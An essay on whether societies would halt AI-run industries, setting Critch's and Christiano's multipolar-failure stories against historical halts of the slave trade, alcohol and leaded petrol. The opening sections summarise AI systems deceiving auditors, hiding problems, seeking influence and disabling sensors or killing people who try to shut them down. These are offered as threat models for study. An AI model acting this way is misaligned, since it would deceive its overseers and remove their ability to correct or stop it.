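# When societies have halted profitable industries, and whether they could halt companies run by AI

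## Stories in which no one stops the companies, and how history can test them

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many competing AI systems and institutions cause together, with no single one responsible. The term comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, where a "unipolar" scenario has one dominant power and a "multipolar" scenario has several. In some well-known multipolar scenarios, the danger comes from ordinary business. Companies hand their management decisions, and then most of their work, to AI systems because companies that do so make more money. The AI-run companies trade increasingly with one another, and over some years people lose the ability to direct them or switch them off.

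In these stories, people see that they are losing control of the companies and some object, but nobody halts the industry. The stories depend on the no-intervention premise, which is that societies will not, or cannot, stop the companies in time. A halt means a deliberate end or suspension of an industry's main activity, whether by law, treaty, order or the firms' own decision. The premise has little to do with computers, so it can be checked against the history of other industries. Governments have halted profitable ones before, including the slave trade, leaded petrol and the manufacture of ozone-destroying chemicals. Which cases are relevant depends on why nobody halts the industry in the stories.

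### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the most detailed of these stories. He tells it several times in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with different details but the same ending.

Version 1a begins with a published algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let the software direct their staff and resolve conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at several levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and form a small economy, trading with one another in materials,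 real estate, construction and utilities. Manufacturers then join them, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. The group, called the production web, can now run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

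Customers have no complaints at this stage. Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximize production in its sector, and people buy a wealth of goods at very low prices. The companies' true objectives, however, are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that their makers tuned for productive business practice early in the boom. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they rely on. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time humanity is certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with its survival, it cannot stop them. The companies no longer have any reason to please anyone, and their operations gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

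In version 1c, Critch has banks and governments respond better. Banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some citizens ask officials to shut the production web down and return to a more human-centred economy, but governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so the web keeps running.

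In Version 1d, all this happens in little more than a year. The story centres on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules and payments run as software, usually on a blockchain, without the managers of an ordinary company. They use "smart contracts", programs that pay automatically when agreed conditions are met. A fictional company, CoinMart, wants people to use its new currency, so it releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build DAOs that broker deals by email and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many can predict human institutions reliably, and some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to make those companies more willing to deal. By day 150 almost every major company has an arrangement with a DAO. Construction of mines and well-defended facilities starts within six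 months. In the second half of the year one rich DAO builds free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, and homeowners who might object receive free cars and yachts. In the second year three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

Critch published this story in 2021, when an obvious objection was that governments had just closed large parts of their economies within weeks. He responds to it in the story. Some officials become worried about the DAOs, "but unlike a pandemic, the DAOs appear to be beneficial", so governments move more slowly and with less coordination. He is claiming that states act faster against things that look harmful than against things that look beneficial. This is one of the few places in these stories where an author says what would have to be different for a halt to happen.

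### An outcome that does not depend on the cast

Critch tells the story in so many versions because he thinks the ending does not depend on who does what. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same outcome whichever actor takes each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different moments, and the group still arrives. Similarly, in version 1b software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and the result is the same as in version 1a. Nor does it matter whether banks automate or lose their business to automated rivals.

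Competition keeps the process on course, because companies that produce faster displace slower ones, and relying on human workers slows a company down. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop that corrects departures from the path. He concludes that shutting down one company or one AI system will not avert the outcome, since others will take over its role. Stopping one may also be harder than changing the arrangement for everyone, just as it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group not to walk to a restaurant than to get one person to leave the group.

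If Critch is right, rules that bound a whole industry are the most informative precedents, and a single firm's decision to quit matters less. But he notes policy research which found that races to the top and to the middle also have historical precedents, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. He also calls the problems in his stories tractable, though he does not try to prove it there. He assumes in a scenario that no one intervenes, but he does not claim that history always goes that way.

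### Christiano's two stories and Clarke's list

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had published a related account two years earlier. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), society comes to pursue whatever its AI systems can measure. Police forces drive down reported crime without necessarily reducing actual crime, and corporations pursue measured profit until most of it comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice problems with the measures and fix them until the fixes become too complex for human reasoning. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because for a while people really are getting richer. Some states do put on the brakes, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

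In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well for as long as that helps them gain it. Their conduct changes during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when automated systems fail one after another and people can no longer recover control. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have moved them to act.

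In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, people consider a halt and decide against it. Automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. After each scandal, such as a factory colluding with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them, people improve the audits and add sensors. For a time, they still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But no country can do this alone without accepting military irrelevance, and the American government has forecasts from its own AI systems of what would happen if China carried on. Meanwhile, people are getting beautiful new homes and can point to no clear harm. AI systems take over the monitoring too, and eventually machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries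 to intervene. Christiano does not offer this as his forecast. In the story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he places it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

He was blunter about the late stage in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and the system could stop them if they tried to reverse course. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly machines, would also oppose the reversal.

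None of this explains in much detail why people would fail to take back control earlier. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Sam Clarke, 2020) lists five mechanisms that might explain it for Christiano's first story. Companies and governments that hold back from using AI lose out in the short run to those that use it, so each waits for the others to hold back first. People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. It is unclear whether the new situation is bad, especially because every measured quantity is improving. Society comes to depend on the systems and stops teaching people the skills to replace them. Finally, the AI systems may resist change by hiding problems or by dividing and defunding the people who want it.

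According to Clarke, the first three mechanisms delay a response and the last two make the loss permanent. To show how strong dependence can be, he asks what would happen if researchers showed that electricity was going to make the distant future worse. He expects people would try to modify the grid and discredit the research, but he doesn't expect anyone would give up electricity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Clarke's post, agreed about dependence and resistance, which were his own main reasons to expect a lasting loss of control. He rated the other three mechanisms as less important.

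### Would not, and could not

If a single AI system becomes overwhelmingly capable within days, nobody has time to react. A writer who describes people losing control over years has to explain why owners, customers and governments carry on despite visible warning signs. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, which would have to be strong. Anyone who doubts the slow stories can therefore set aside questions about the technology and look at whether competition has ever been strong enough to keep governments from acting on such warnings.

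The stories give quite different reasons for inaction, and the reasons apply at different times.

| Why no halt comes | Where the reason appears | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in law | Versions 1a and 1c | While a halt is still possible |
| Regulators cannot follow the companies' transactions | Version 1a | While a halt is still possible |
| Countries that regulate lightly get ahead | Version 1c; both of Christiano's stories, with military power added | While a halt is still possible |
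| The public is delighted, and news sites run by the DAOs encourage it | Version 1d | While a halt is still possible |
| People rely on the companies for basic needs | Versions 1a, 1c and 1d | From the middle of the story to the end |
| A shutdown would mean civil war | Version 1c | From the middle of the story to the end |
| The companies' facilities are too well defended | Versions 1a, 1c and 1d | At the end |

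The upper rows are reasons why societies would not act, the last two are reasons why they could not, and dependence belongs to both. In Critch's versions, people become collectively certain of the danger only after they have lost the ability to stop the companies, so the early reasons have to hold until then. If they give way sooner, societies would act while they still could, and the defended facilities would not matter.

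Some of the early reasons look weaker than others. Even Critch doesn't need the one about regulators, since he drops the missing paper trail from version 1c and gets the same ending with better-informed governments. The legal reason rests on the consumer welfare standard, the test in American competition law of whether a company's conduct harms consumers, chiefly through higher prices. Very cheap goods would pass that test, but it applies to competition cases, and a legislature can ban a product without using it. Rivalry between countries recurs in the work of both authors and seems to be the strongest reason.

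### What a precedent can and cannot show

People often confuse the claim that societies never stop profitable industries with the claim that they would not stop the AI-run companies in the stories. A single genuine halt refutes the first claim, but past halts cannot refute the second, because someone who believes it can accept them all and reply that the slave trade or leaded petrol was a different kind of thing.

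Many claims in the table above fall between these two, and history can test them. Two examples are that governments do not halt an industry whose products the public enjoys, and that no country halts alone what its rivals continue. A past halt of an industry whose products people enjoyed would count against the first claim, and a halt that one country carried out alone, at a real loss to itself, would count against the second. Neither would count against any other reason. To use a past halt as evidence, we therefore need to know which of the obstacles in the stories were present when it happened.

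Choosing the cases is a harder problem. Clarke also used precedents: climate change, the agricultural revolution and the colonisation of New Zealand, in which Māori chiefs each had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, but Māori as a whole lost much of their say over the country's future. In all three, people failed to reverse course. He thought they made a permanent loss of control more plausible, but called the reasoning "far from decisive" and suggested that future work look for cases in which the mechanisms did not play out. Collections of successful restraint have the opposite bias. Either kind of list contains cases picked by how they ended, so it cannot show why people reversed course in some cases and not in others.

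Suppose that campaigners have seriously challenged a hundred entrenched industries, meaning profitable ones with political defenders and many customers or other industries relying on them. Ten were halted, and all ten had a good substitute. How strongly this suggests that substitutes make halts possible depends on how many of the 90 surviving industries also had one. If 60 did, then 10 of the 70 industries with a substitute were halted, or one in seven, compared with one in ten overall. If only 5 did, the figure is 10 out of 15, or two in three. The ten successes are the same in both cases, so we also have to count the failures to judge how closely substitutes are linked to halts.

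No one has a complete set of cases, and those in the following sections are not a random sample. But we can include halts that were partial, slow or later reversed along with the clean successes, and ask the same questions about each. Even then, whichever cases we choose, the record covers only industries run by people, and only disasters that left historians alive to describe them.

Seven questions recur through the cases:

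- Dependence: how far did people's daily needs and the state's revenue rely on the industry? A government that takes away something people cannot do without has to fight its own citizens, which is the situation in version 1c.
- Visible harm: could ordinary people, courts and officials see the damage and trace it to the industry? All the stories involve harm that stays hidden, or looks like a benefit, until late.
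- Substitute: was there a product or way of working that could replace what the halt removed? With a substitute to hand, customers are switching suppliers. Without one they are giving something up.
- Split among firms: did some companies in the industry stand to gain from the halt, or at least break ranks? Lobbying of the kind Clarke describes works best when the whole industry wants the same thing.
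- Point of control: was there a small number of plants, firms or supplies through which the state could enforce the halt? Where production is scattered, as it is among the DAOs, a ban may only move it somewhere else.
- Who paid: which people bore the cost, and did anyone compensate them? Those who expect to lose most will resist hardest, and what they receive can decide whether a law passes at all.
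- Whether the halt lasted: did the industry come back, or simply move abroad? The stories run for years and across many countries, so a pause in one country would only postpone the ending.

How long each halt took also matters, because people in these stories have limited time to act. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* centres on a world where about three years pass between the first strange developments and the point where people can no longer keep up with progress at all. Christiano guessed that this interval could be anywhere from 3 to 30 years, and in Critch's version 1d people have less than two years to act. A phase-out that takes four decades may be a major public health success and still be far too slow for any of these scenarios.

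## Slavery and alcohol: two trades abolished, 1807 to 1933

At the start of the nineteenth century the Atlantic slave economy was still growing, and Britain led it. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. British West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Great Britain's national income. Kaufmann and Pape collected these figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), which tries to explain why any state would pay heavily for a moral cause abroad. They found only one clear case, Britain's campaign against the slave trade from 1807 to 1867.

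Parliament dealt with the slave trade and slavery separately. In 1807 it banned British subjects from buying people in Africa and shipping them to the Americas. Plantation owners in the colonies kept the people they already held, about 700,000 in the West Indies, and Parliament did not free them until the 1830s.

### How the ban of 1807 passed

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, and a 1772 court case established that any slave who reached Britain became free. People knew about the harm, but it happened an ocean away, and there was no significant campaign against the slave trade before the 1780s.

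The campaign drew its main support from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also included the aristocracy and the established Church. Many believed God would punish England for tolerating slavery, so the prospect of lower exports did not deter them. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose African customers. In 1791 and 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. The House of Commons passed an abolition bill in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives into opposing all reform, and abolition stalled for more than a decade.

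Neither side had many committed votes in the Commons. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, could count on about thirty members. The West India interest, a group of planters, merchants and shippers who made their money from the colonies, had between twenty and thirty-six. The other members decided on other grounds. Conservatives wanted to look responsive to public opinion, and abolition was an easier concession than widening the vote because its effects would fall mainly overseas. The Whigs, the smaller and more reform-minded party, accepted abolition as the most reform they could get. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which a mainstream party adopts a moral minority's cause for its own political advantage. Parliament banned the slave trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and the rest of it a year later, twenty years after abolitionists had set up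 their national committee.

The industry had fewer votes than its wealth would suggest. Even in Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, voters in 1806 replaced a well-known spokesman for the West India interest with a candidate who favoured abolition.

### Was the trade already failing?

British abolition is a much weaker precedent if slavery was already dying out. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it was. In his account, as summarised in a New York Review of Books review of later work, the British Caribbean went into lasting decline after the American War of Independence, with exhausted soil, inefficient labour and heavy debts. Only a protected home market kept the planters in business, and it led them to grow too much sugar. Britain was meanwhile moving towards free trade, so the colonies became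 an obstacle to its progress. Williams admired the abolitionists as propagandists but thought that overproduction had forced Parliament to act in both 1807 and 1833.

*Econocide* (Drescher 1977) argued the opposite, that Britain had destroyed a valuable part of its own economy under public pressure. Like Williams, Drescher used statistics of British overseas trade. They showed trade with the West Indies rising sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The region's share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of African labour. Britain also had the naval power, and rich uncultivated land in Trinidad and Guiana, to expand much further.

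The reviewer complains that neither Drescher nor his allies explained why many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. Older islands such as Barbados may have shaped the popular picture more than the new frontier colonies did. Some historians still defend a version of the decline thesis. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden as the dissenters. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, describes the controversy as one of the liveliest and longest-lived in the field.

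A temporary glut of sugar could have made a ban on new slaves easier to vote for in 1807, but later events suggest that the business still had a future. In the thirty-five years after the ban, sugar output fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 per cent in competing slave economies. The economic historian David Eltis concluded that slave labour reached its greatest economic importance after Britain and the United States had outlawed the overseas slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape regard the decline thesis as discredited.

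The 1807 ban on the slave trade counts as the halt of a profitable industry. Emancipation in 1833 is a less clear case, because the ban had left the planters poorer and less influential than they would have been if the trade had continued. Deaths outnumbered births among enslaved people in most of the Caribbean, so plantations there needed a constant supply of new captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until 1834.

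Eltis also keeps part of Williams's argument. He suggests that industrial employers came to value workers who responded to wages and spent them on goods, and that this made forced labour look wrong as well as old-fashioned. If he is right, economic change helped turn opinion against slavery while it was still profitable.

### Buying out the slaveholders

Abolitionists had expected the end of the slave trade to improve conditions on the plantations and lead gradually to the end of slavery, but by 1823 they could see that it had not. *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) traces the ten years that followed. Thomas Fowell Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, at first asked only for gradual emancipation. Over the winter of 1831–32, around 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica, and Parliament received reports of how brutally the colonial authorities put down the rising. Members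 who wanted immediate emancipation now argued that it would prevent civil war in the colonies.

The 1832 election was the first after a reform that widened the vote and abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies that planters had used to place allies in Parliament. Campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for immediate abolition, and more than 200 who did so won seats. The West India interest's core support in the Commons fell to between twelve and nineteen MPs. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, more than 250 times the number who signed petitions against it.

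The planters still got most of what they asked for. Parliament agreed to pay slaveholders £20 million, which HM Treasury (2018) puts at about 40 per cent of the government's total spending in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt imply a national income of around £355 million, so the payment was between 5 and 6 per cent of a year's national income. It came to roughly £25 for each of the more than 800,000 enslaved people. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), the government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and issued government stock for the remaining £5 million. It had never before added so much to the national debt in peacetime. The Treasury did not redeem the debt until 2015, more because of the kind of bond than the size of the sum.

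The formerly enslaved received no compensation. The law freed only children under six at once. Adults had to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, but Parliament ended the arrangement after four, on 1 August 1838. The taxpayer-funded compensation to owners bought off an opposition that had already lost the election. Payments to German utilities similarly eased the closure of nuclear plants much later.

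### The price of stopping alone

Other countries did not follow Britain's lead, and the trade moved to their ships. Slavers could easily change flags, and international law barred searches of merchant ships on the high seas unless the ships' own government had agreed to them. Traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

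Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their output between 1975 and 1996 in untied development aid, which the recipient can spend anywhere.

| Loss to Britain | Yearly average, 1808–67 (% of national income) |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 |
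| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The lines add up to 1.95 rather than 1.78, so the breakdown is only approximate. About three-quarters of the loss is trade that Britain gave up, and that amount depends on how much Britain would have traded if it had carried on, which nobody can observe. The figures for state spending are firmer and much smaller. The estimate also leaves out about 5,000 British deaths, most from disease off West Africa, and a series of quarrels with France and the United States.

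The estimate still bears directly on the claim that no country will stop a trade alone while its rivals continue it. Britain stopped during a war with France and kept the policy for sixty years while its competitors took the business. But Britain was the strongest naval power in the world, and losing sugar markets to Cuba and Brazil did not threaten its survival. In Christiano's stories, a country that stops faces military irrelevance, and Britain's record does not show that a state would accept that.

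British consumers opposed slavery less steadfastly than their governments did, and Britain still depended on slave-grown sugar and cotton from abroad after Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies. Between 1835 and 1846, duties that favoured sugar from the British colonies cost consumers £5 million or more a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, and cheap slave-grown sugar came in from Cuba and Brazil. Sugar became a larger part of the working-class diet than of the upper-class one. Nearly all the cotton for Britain's textile mills came from slave plantations until the end of the American Civil War.

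Historians disagree about how much the navy achieved. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, and over the whole campaign the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) rates their effect on the trade as modest at best. Eltis estimates that without any British pressure, traders would have shipped about 290,000 more people, on top of the 2.25 million they landed between 1811 and 1860. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending roughly 80 per cent of the trade.

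These judgements are easier to reconcile if we separate patrols at sea from pressure on the buyers. Ships could avoid patrols by changing flags, and by mid-century nearly 80 per cent of slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese colours. Plantations could not move, so pressure on their owners was harder to escape. The large drop came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, outlawed the trade in 1850 and enforced the law, after British warships had attacked slavers in its waters. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. The Atlantic trade effectively ended sixty years after the ban of 1807.

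### Why the United States did not buy its way out

The United States banned slave imports in 1808, but losing the trade did far less damage to slavery there than in the Caribbean. The enslaved population of the American South grew quickly through births, and over fifty years owners moved some 900,000 people from the eastern seaboard to new land further west. Slavery was still flourishing in 1860, when Southerners held almost four million people. Economic historians estimate their total market price at the time at roughly $3 billion or more, which was more than Americans had invested in all their railways and factories.

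Opponents of slavery in the United States had no workable legal way to end it nationwide. The Constitution left slavery to the states, and even Abraham Lincoln accepted that Congress could not abolish it in the states where it existed. Northern states with few slaves had passed laws that freed them gradually, but no state in the Deep South was going to do the same. A constitutional amendment needs the consent of three-quarters of the states. In 1860 slavery was legal in fifteen of the thirty-three, enough to block an amendment until the country had sixty states. In 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories either.

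Buying everyone's freedom was no easier. The federal government spent about $63 million in 1860, so paying market prices would have taken nearly fifty years of its entire budget, while Britain had needed less than half of one year's. Owners also had to be willing to sell. In 1862, a year into the war, Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free people gradually. He calculated that freeing everyone enslaved there at $400 a person would cost less than eighty-seven days of fighting. Most of those states' congressmen rejected the offer. The government paid owners for emancipation only in the District of Columbia, which Congress governed directly, and this freed about 3,000 people.

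Critch's version 1c ends with officials who can find no way to shut the companies down short of civil war. The United States reached that point over slavery before anyone had tried to halt it in the South. Lincoln's party had promised in 1860 only to stop slavery spreading, and seven states left the Union before he took office. Slaveholders judged that a government hostile to their future was dangerous enough to justify leaving, and they seceded while they still had a chance of winning. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865 without compensating slaveholders, and the Fourteenth forbade the federal and state governments to pay them compensation.

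American slavery was larger than British colonial slavery, but where the slaveholders lived probably mattered as much as the difference in size. West Indian planters depended on British troops for protection and lived under a Parliament in which the colonies had no seats. Southern planters controlled state governments, held seats in Congress and could raise an army from the people around them. Ending slavery in America therefore meant imposing a halt on half the country rather than on distant colonies.

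### The income tax and the end of legal drink

Alcohol posed a different problem because the American government depended on taxing it. Before 1913 the government had no permanent income tax and relied mainly on customs duties and liquor taxes, with liquor taxes bringing in about a third of its revenue. If Congress had banned alcohol, it could not easily have replaced that money.

The temperance movement had been campaigning for the better part of a century. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *The Price of Prohibition*, argue that it finally succeeded because the income tax, introduced in 1913, made the federal government less dependent on liquor taxes. The First World War pushed income tax revenue far above what politicians had expected. By 1920 the tax supplied 70.3 per cent of federal revenue, according to Boudreaux (2023), in *One Good Outcome of the Great Depression*. In Reason's *The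 Politics of Prohibition*, he puts the share at two-thirds and says the tax raised nine times as much as liquor taxes and customs duties combined. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in January 1920 and banned the making, transport and sale of intoxicating drink, though not drinking itself.

The timing fits, but this is one case, and other things changed in the same years. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* points out that voters had already approved a wave of state bans. The war had turned many Americans against the German families who owned large breweries, and it gave Congress a reason to save grain. The income tax is better understood as making an already popular ban affordable. That would also explain why such an old movement succeeded nationally only then.

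Prohibition shows that a government can halt an industry whose products people enjoy. Its effect on drinking is harder to establish, because nobody kept records of illegal sales. In a 1991 paper, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption from things that vary with it, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. They found that it fell at first to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Consumption just after repeal was about the same as in the last years of the ban, and it took roughly another decade to return to the old level.

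The law may not have caused all of the fall in drinking that they estimate, because many states were dry before 1920 and wartime restrictions had already cut supply. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, tried to isolate the law's effect and concluded that it was modest and may even have increased drinking. He offers three possible explanations: drinkers may not care much about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may hardly have risen because illegal sellers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. Existing data give some support to the last explanation.

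The price explanation fits how people make alcohol. Federal agents could close a licensed brewery or distillery in a day, and the owners received no compensation. But anyone with sugar or fruit could replace a little of the output at home, and smugglers could bring in more from Canada. The government could control the supply through the large plants only while alcohol was legal and people had no reason to buy it elsewhere.

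### Repeal

The Great Depression then cut the income-tax revenue that had made Prohibition affordable. That revenue fell by nearly 70 per cent between 1930 and 1933, and Congress needed money. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the search for revenue drove repeal and that Americans' moral views of drink had little to do with it. Wealthy campaigners for repeal, including members of the du Pont family, hoped that liquor taxes would replace some of the taxes on their incomes. Boudreaux notes that most income-tax payers did get a tax cut, but the richest did not.

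Supporters of repeal also promised jobs in breweries, bottling plants and barley fields, at a time when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Revenue probably doesn't fully explain repeal, because voters had also spent thirteen years watching what enforcement did to crime and policing in their own cities. But it does account well for the speed of repeal. Congress sent the repeal amendment to the states in February 1933, and within weeks of taking office in March, Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that allowed weak beer and taxed every barrel. By 5 December, enough states had ratified the amendment to end Prohibition, which had lasted not quite fourteen years.

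Repeal returned the decision to the states, and some kept their bans. Mississippi did so until 1966.

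## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Prohibition banned the sale of alcohol, but many people went on buying it illegally. Opponents of leaded petrol asked only that refiners leave out one ingredient, which would have let motorists carry on driving. Even so, American filling stations sold leaded petrol for almost 73 years, from February 1923 to the end of 1995. Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, did so in 2021.

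### A penny's worth in every gallon

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it. Sometimes the mixture ignites too early, with a noise that engineers call knock. Knock wastes power and damages the engine, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. Higher compression makes an engine more powerful but also makes knock worse, so carmakers badly wanted a cure. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

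On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley's researchers at General Motors (GM) found that 2 to 4 grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would prevent knock in a gallon of petrol. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reconstructs what followed, largely from company papers. The dose cost about a penny, and Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Within a decade the profits were ten times that. Refiners got a cheap way to improve their petrol, and carmakers could sell stronger engines that needed the better fuel. GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive.

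Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, warned GM that it was "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether the new fuel might be a serious menace to health. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously, although it had no experimental data. Sales began a few weeks later.

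### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In October 1924 men who made the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Some had been recovering metal from the reactors with shovels and boots while breathing concentrated lead vapour. Kovarik counts seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two at GM's works in Dayton, Ohio. The story made front pages around the world. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant and, like New York City and Philadelphia, banned sales of leaded petrol.

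Officials acted within weeks because the harm was sudden and anyone could trace it to one building. The risk to the public was much harder to see, since it came from small doses over many years. The US Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let GM control the results and decide when to release them. Four days after the Bayway story broke, the Bureau reported that the chance of a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets was "seemingly remote".

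The Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, called a conference for 20 May 1925. Industry representatives argued that there was no alternative to lead, and Standard Oil's Frank Howard likened the additive to "a gift from heaven". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an authority on industrial poisoning, told GM's research chief, Charles Kettering, that thousands of things would be better than lead. The organisers had planned four or five days, partly to hear from people who claimed to have other additives, but at the last minute they decided that alternatives were outside their remit and finished in one day.

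Historians disagree about whether the United States could have done without lead. Rosner and Markowitz showed in *A 'Gift of God'?* that experts had openly debated the health risk in the 1920s, but they later wrote that lead had made the modern car possible. Kovarik disagrees, pointing out that about two dozen other industrial countries were already using alcohol blends, and that petrol with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did. Standard Oil sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington that was too well established to replace with Ethyl.

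Kovarik's evidence shows that substitutes existed, but it is weaker on whether they could have supplied the whole country at a similar price. Ford reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of a 10 per cent blend would have cost a cent or two and replaced a tenth of the petrol. But Ford, a rival of GM, had its own reasons to promote alcohol. Prohibition, then in its sixth year, probably also made alcohol harder to supply.

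A committee of medical experts from six universities then had a few months to judge the risk. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. For the general public they relied on a test by Ethyl, whose chemists could not find 70 per cent of the lead in the exhaust and reasoned that it must stay in the engine. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue. According to Kovarik's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought the study "half baked", and independent testing did not begin until the 1960s.

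### Forty years of the industry's own research

Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. Most of the research on its safety came from Robert Kehoe, a professor at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood. He put that level at 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults, after experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead until a doctor could detect its effects. The method was bad at finding slow damage and could not show what lead did to children. Doctors used his threshold to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

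In Christiano's stories, companies collude with auditors or deceive them. Ethyl had little need to do either, because the leading expert on its product was already on its payroll.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who was trying to date the Earth by measuring how much uranium in meteorites had decayed into lead. Lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair kept contaminating the samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If he was right, the levels Kehoe called normal were typical of a polluted century and were not evidence of safety.

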